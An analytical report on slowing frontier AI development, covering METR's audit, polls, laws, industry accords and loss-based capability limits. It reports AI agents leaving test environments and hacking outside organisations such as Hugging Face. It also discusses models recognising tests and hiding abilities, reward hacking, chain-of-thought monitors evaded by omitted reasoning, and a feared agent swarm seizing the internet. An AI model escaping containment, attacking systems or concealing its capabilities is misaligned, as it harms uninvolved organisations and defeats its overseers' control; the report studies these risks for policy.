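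One problem was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought it had too few participants, answer options that were too coarse and badly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Earlier METR research had shown that people are poor at judging how AI affects their work, as when programmers believed it had sped them up although it had slowed them down.

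A bigger gap in the argument itself was that Anthropic had considered whether AI could fully automate research, but not whether AI might greatly speed it up before then. With such a speedup, a company could reach dangerous capabilities much sooner than expected while people were still doing part of the work. METR later estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which shows that the omission mattered.

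METR still agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. But by then Opus 4.6 had been in use for some time, METR's own tests had found limits to what the model could do, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in an important field. This evidence is fairly strong for a widely used model, but a company can't collect it before release.

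METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report and wrote a second review that took those changes into account. The audit therefore had some effect on what Anthropic told the public, but it could not have affected the decision to release Opus 4.6, because customers already had the model.

### Agents that left their tests

In summer 2026, AI agents being tested at several companies left their test environments and broke into outside systems. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, reports that the victims included private companies, research institutions and government agencies. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and neither company knew at first.

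The incidents weaken the usual distinction between present and future harm. They harmed real organisations, and they were also the kind of failure that people worried about catastrophe had warned of, because the developers lost control of their own systems. Developers can fairly say that the damage was small and that they learned from it, but the affected organisations had never agreed to take part in a test.

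The Future of Life Institute collected its evidence before OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face attack in July. It recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before allowing broad internal use. The attack made this advice look sensible because the agents were running on unreleased models.

OpenAI added safety tests before it released GPT-6 Astra. In September it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, over safety concerns. It also postponed its sale of shares to the public. Pointer doesn't say whether the summer's incidents caused the cancellation or the postponement. Anthropic said in November that it had delayed part of a model's training to improve security.

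Outsiders can easily see delays like these and company leaders' calls in September for a slowdown, but they have a much harder time checking whether the companies now isolate test agents properly. Proper isolation would do more to prevent another attack.

### What Americans say about the pace

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI technology was developing too quickly in the country, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. The figure was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Another 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

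Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found almost the same result in February, before the summer's incidents. In that poll, 63% said "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". The other 16% said they were not sure, whereas almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three answers. In the AP-NORC poll, the combined share for "about right" and "too slow" was 14 points higher than in Pew's. This is most likely because people with no firm opinion choose "about right" when they have to choose something, though opinions may also have changed in the seven months between the polls.

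"Not sure" answers can make two polls that largely agree seem to disagree. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said a bad thing. The rest were unsure or didn't answer.

Ten days later, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave Americans four options. Of those polled, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, a total of 77%. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that 14% preferred the current pace and 5% a faster one. Among people who gave an opinion, about 80% favoured slower development in both polls.

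Support for stopping altogether depends much more on the wording. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found hardly any in a poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. A ban was far more popular in the AI Policy Institute's January 2025 poll of 1,228 people, which Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* describes.

| Poll | What a stop meant | Share in favour |
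|---|---|---|
| CBS News, September 2026 | Stopping AI completely | "Very few" |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stopping powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | Banning more powerful AI, when the only other choice was no regulation at all | 48% |

The people who chose a ban in the last of these polls didn't necessarily want one. When the same poll offered safety requirements and government approval before release, 73% supported them. A campaigner could cite the 48% as support for a ban, and a company could cite the CBS News poll as proof that people want development to continue, but neither result fully describes public opinion.

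Questions about superintelligence have the same problem. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Few people would want a superhuman AI that was unsafe and uncontrollable, so the question encourages this answer. It also doesn't define what would count as proof, and most of the disagreement is about that.

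### Safety, China and whom to trust

Large majorities also choose safety when pollsters set it against speed. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the world, while 23% thought the opposite. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% wanted to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 to choose between a careful approach that would manage risks and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach.

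Support for American leadership in AI is much higher when polls don't make people choose between leadership and safety. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in a June survey of 3,488 adults, 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and another 34% considered it somewhat important. Most people in the CBS News poll thought the country had to develop AI faster than China. Many Americans evidently want their country to slow down and stay ahead, which is possible only if its lead is large enough or China slows down too.

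None of these questions describes a specific harm from delay. A person who supports safety rules "even if" they slow AI down might answer differently if the delay meant a cancer drug would arrive two years later. Developers can fairly object that the polls make the downsides of caution look small. The questions also leave out any specific disaster that more caution might prevent.

Developers can also point out that people keep using their products. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 49% of the 5,119 adults in Pew's February survey used chatbots. But people can use a chatbot without approving of how fast newer ones are arriving. Voters already preferred caution in 2023, when a poll reported by Vox found that 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Developers went faster over the following three years, so public opinion had little visible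 effect on the pace.

Americans are less clear about who should set the limits. When Fox News asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Pew's February survey, 59% distrusted companies to manage AI responsibly, and 67% distrusted the government to regulate it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. A person can hold both views of the government, distrusting it because it has done too little.

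## What governments and companies have done to set limits or slow down

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI lab in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and they asked governments to impose one if the companies would not.

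No leading developer agreed to pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and Musk launched xAI in July. Altman had said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so OpenAI may have done roughly what the letter asked without changing its plans. It would have been hard to tell whether it had, because the letter included no test for whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4".

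In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. The statement was not binding and didn't specify who would judge whether its conditions had been met.

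### Laws in Europe and the United States

Unlike the signers of a letter, regulators can demand documents and impose fines. Three laws deal specifically with the most powerful models. Each covers models based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
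| Strictest rules apply to | Models above 10²⁵ operations, by presumption | Models above 10²⁶ operations, from developers with revenue over $500 million | Much the same as in California |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
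| Regulator can keep a model off the market | Yes | No | No |

All three mainly require developers to assess risks, describe their precautions and report accidents. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale, as The Next Web explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A company might accept a fine of 3% of annual turnover, about 11 days' revenue, as a cost of moving fast, but losing access to the European market would hurt it far more.

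The Commission may soon use these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, because their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Act would not apply to some of a company's most dangerous work, as long as the company did not release the model.

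California and New York both considered stronger AI laws than the ones they enacted. California's SB 1047 would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later, he signed SB 53, which has neither rule. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Before signing it in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million.

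California's threshold may already be out of date. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If that figure includes everything SB 53 counts, those models fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model. A developer that has trained even one larger model still has to publish a safety framework. Under the law, a state agency is to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

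Federal policy has been less stable. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to put advanced systems through a government testing programme before release or face fines of at least $1 million a day. That December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

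American officials can delay the release of an AI model without a new law. In 2026 they held back releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, then allowed them. These delays postpone customers' access to a model, but the company can keep using it internally.

### The staff petition and Amodei's plan

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the employees came from nearly a dozen firms and included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face days earlier.

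The petition asked for the means to slow down later. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, but doing so committed them to very little.

Amodei's essay of 12 September asked for more. He had come to fear that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet using a network of hijacked computers. Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

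1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Some banks already have government supervisors working alongside their staff.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

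Anthropic promised to take the first step alone, and by late November it had begun working with outside evaluators. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes Altman as responding, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Altman also supported giving outside evaluators access. Musk joined the call for a slowdown, but this agreement in principle left open how much anyone would slow down.

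On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, companies would have to assess the risks of models they use only internally, admit embedded evaluators, and submit to tests by government agencies or authorised outsiders, who could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Regulators could also stop the training of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. A new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build its successor.

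Amodei still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable. He admits that leading the industry gives Anthropic more influence over rivals' safety practices but also speeds the industry up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad tradeoff. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate, and that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei concedes that a company can do so from behind, though less powerfully. That weakens the case for pushing the frontier forward, since a company could follow the leader closely and still show that careful methods are commercially viable.

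### What a waiting period would do

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. During those two weeks, staff may not use a newly trained model for research on making the next one more capable.

A wait delays research by less than its full length, because staff can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old one did, and the company has to wait *w* days before using it. If the next model takes longer than that to build, the wait adds:

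Extra days = w × (1 − 1/k)

| Waiting period | New model makes research 1.5 times as fast | New model makes research 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5 days | 9 days |
| 60 days | 20 days | 40 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 60 days |

If each model normally takes 180 days to build, Anthropic's 14-day rule would add about 3% to that time in the slower case, while a 90-day rule would add 17%. The delay grows when each model speeds up research more, which is when people most want to slow development. A 90-day wait would also limit a chain of models, each helping to build the next, to about four steps a year, compared with up to 26 under a 14-day wait.

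The rule would be hard to enforce unless inspectors could see what staff were doing with the new model. For example, staff would presumably be allowed to test it for security flaws, but they might use the same coding session to write a faster training program.

### The White House accord

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI unit competes with the others. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out four layers of control:

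- Developers monitor their models during training and use, and make sure the models don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An external auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. The companies are supposed to work out standards together, but until they do, each could choose an auditor and a method that suit it.

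On 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying out the promises, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January.

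These steps could catch failures like the agents' escape in the summer, because someone other than the developers would check the test environments. But the accord doesn't limit capability, so a company could follow every part of it and still train its next model as quickly as before.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence

On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The plan builds on an essay Pachocki published eight days earlier, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They would allow the limits to rise as safety methods and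 human abilities improved, but a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. This is closer to the 2025 call for a ban than one might expect, and both leave the final decision to society. The difference is that OpenAI wants to keep building more capable systems in the meantime.

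A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. A program gives the model a passage it hasn't seen and records the probability, *p*, that the model assigned to each word or piece of a word that actually came next. Then:

Perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, the same uncertainty as choosing among eight equally likely words. A model that gives one right word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/32 also scores 8 over the two. A lower score is better, and a model that predicted every word correctly with certainty would score 1.

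In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss in the scaling formulas. The other two columns are based on the usual assumption that this is the natural logarithm.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical chance given to the right piece of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
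| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Pachocki argues that these seemingly small differences came with large changes in ability. Nobody knew in advance that conversation would appear near 0.99 or original mathematics near 0.76. A limit on perplexity could stop developers before they reached the next abilities that nobody has thought of, which a list of known dangers can't cover. He also warns that as soon as 2027, AI could produce many better training methods, faster than researchers could improve their monitoring.

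Pachocki wants developers to stop at an agreed limit until researchers reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another AI system reads the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. Chain-of-thought monitoring fails if the written reasoning leaves out the model's real reasons.

Nobody can break the proposed limit until the companies fill in its missing details. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* adds that he didn't say exactly what the milestone would be or who would verify it.

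Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal computer code, which rivals don't have. Even on the same passage, the score depends on how a model divides up text. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, with a total loss of 80. A model that divides the passage into 100 pieces has a log-perplexity of 0.8, while one that divides it into 80 longer pieces has a log-perplexity of 1.0. Evaluators can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of pieces. Finding a passage that no company has trained on and that gives none of their models an advantage is much harder.

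### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool and supports shared measures for pacing, but argues that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The main one is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which can make a model far more capable without changing its loss. Faisal gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

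| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Loss also failed to track capability in Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. If the signers of the 2023 letter had defined "more powerful than GPT-4" by loss, o3 would hardly have counted.

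Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit on pretraining loss could therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in those years. Pretraining has since started to improve quickly again, so such a limit would matter more now than in 2024.

Kaplan also thinks companies could game the measure. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he warns that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning. If the rewards are badly designed, a model can learn to cheat to get a high score. Kaplan argues that larger pretrained models may be safer, citing Anthropic's automated measure of misaligned behaviour, on which the larger Fable 5.2 scores lower (2.67) than Haiku 5.5 (3.19). He admits that larger models are also better at noticing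 that they are being tested, which complicates the comparison.

His evidence shows that a limit based on loss alone would not work, but Pachocki had not proposed one. Pachocki wanted "perplexity and other measurements", and listed progress outside pretraining as one weakness of his measure. The two disagree mostly about how heavily a limit should rely on loss.

Kaplan would use a test of finished models such as the Epoch index, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up research. These are closer than loss to what people fear. But a finished model may recognise a test and hide what it can do, a problem that loss largely avoids. Test results also depend on the harness, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A useful agreement would probably need both kinds of measure, with loss as an early warning and capability tests to catch what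 it misses.

### Who checks, and are companies allowed to agree?

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's loss figures because the test data are private. Anthropic's figures have the same problem. Evaluators embedded in a company could watch it take the measurements, but if the company can redact what they publish, it still controls what the public learns.

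To enforce a limit on computing power, inspectors would have to decide what each chip was being used for. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose counting the computing power a company spends on making AI more capable, while exempting some safety work and product development. Because companies would have an incentive to relabel their research as exempt, Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. They would ignore anything that uses very little computing power.

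That last rule makes inspection easier but leaves a gap. Researchers might find a better training method with a few small experiments, which could then make every large training run more effective. The strictest alternative is to count everything an AI company does. That would be simple to check, but the company would gain nothing by moving chips from capability research to safety.

Antitrust law is another obstacle. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually raise prices. A court could view an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models in much the same way, whatever their reasons. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants governments to help arrange the discussions and to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

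An exemption would have to be narrow, because companies meeting to agree on a loss limit could easily also agree on prices or on how to keep out a new competitor. A law that imposed the limit would avoid this risk and would also bind companies that refused to join an agreement. Pachocki's plan may partly avoid the risk too, since each company could announce that it was adopting the same published limit without signing a contract with its rivals, but any company could then withdraw.

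### If China doesn't slow down

Amodei's concern about secret cheating applies to any agreement with China. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but that is a much smaller step than letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

An American slowdown might not need China's agreement, because it could slow Chinese developers too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies so closely. They train their models on the answers of American ones, copy proven methods and learn from published research, and some obtain chips or secrets illegally.

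If so, slowing the leader also slows the follower, though not by the same amount. Suppose American companies held back each new model for six months. Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the real gap might stay the same or widen. Customers could still think it had narrowed, because newly released Chinese models might be nearly as good as the American models on sale. Limiting the computing power or methods American companies use would reduce their lead more, but ChinaTalk doubts that they would lose it.

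These estimates are uncertain, and Chinese companies might spend more on their own research once they had less to copy. The theft of a model would also undo the effect of delaying its release. Still, people who argue that any delay would give China the lead assume that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress, and there is good evidence that much of it does.

### Has anything slowed AI down?

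The clearest examples of restraint are two delays that companies imposed on themselves. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. It says the pause came at "a real competitive cost" but has not said how much progress it lost. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to La Nación, the company also moved more than 100 people from capability research to safety and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws. Anthropic says no incident prompted the delay.

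If METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, six weeks is a little over a third of a doubling. By this rough calculation, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would then have models with a horizon about 23% shorter on any given date than if it had not stopped. Anthropic delayed only one stage of training, so the real effect is probably smaller. Progress could also continue as fast as before once the delay ended.

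Published trends show no slowdown so far. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term investment in research and computing. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months after its pause.

The 2023 letter, the state laws and the companies' earlier promises did not prevent AI from improving faster in 2026 than before. It is too early to judge the steps taken since September by these trends, because developers had already trained many of the models by then. Any effect of Anthropic's delay should appear in its internal models during 2027.

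Public models may be a poor guide to how fast AI is advancing. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's recent acceleration is clear only in data that include its unreleased models. A rule that takes effect when a model is released could make progress look slower from outside while the company used its best systems to build the next ones. The rule could also free some computing power for that research, since an unreleased model has no customers to serve.
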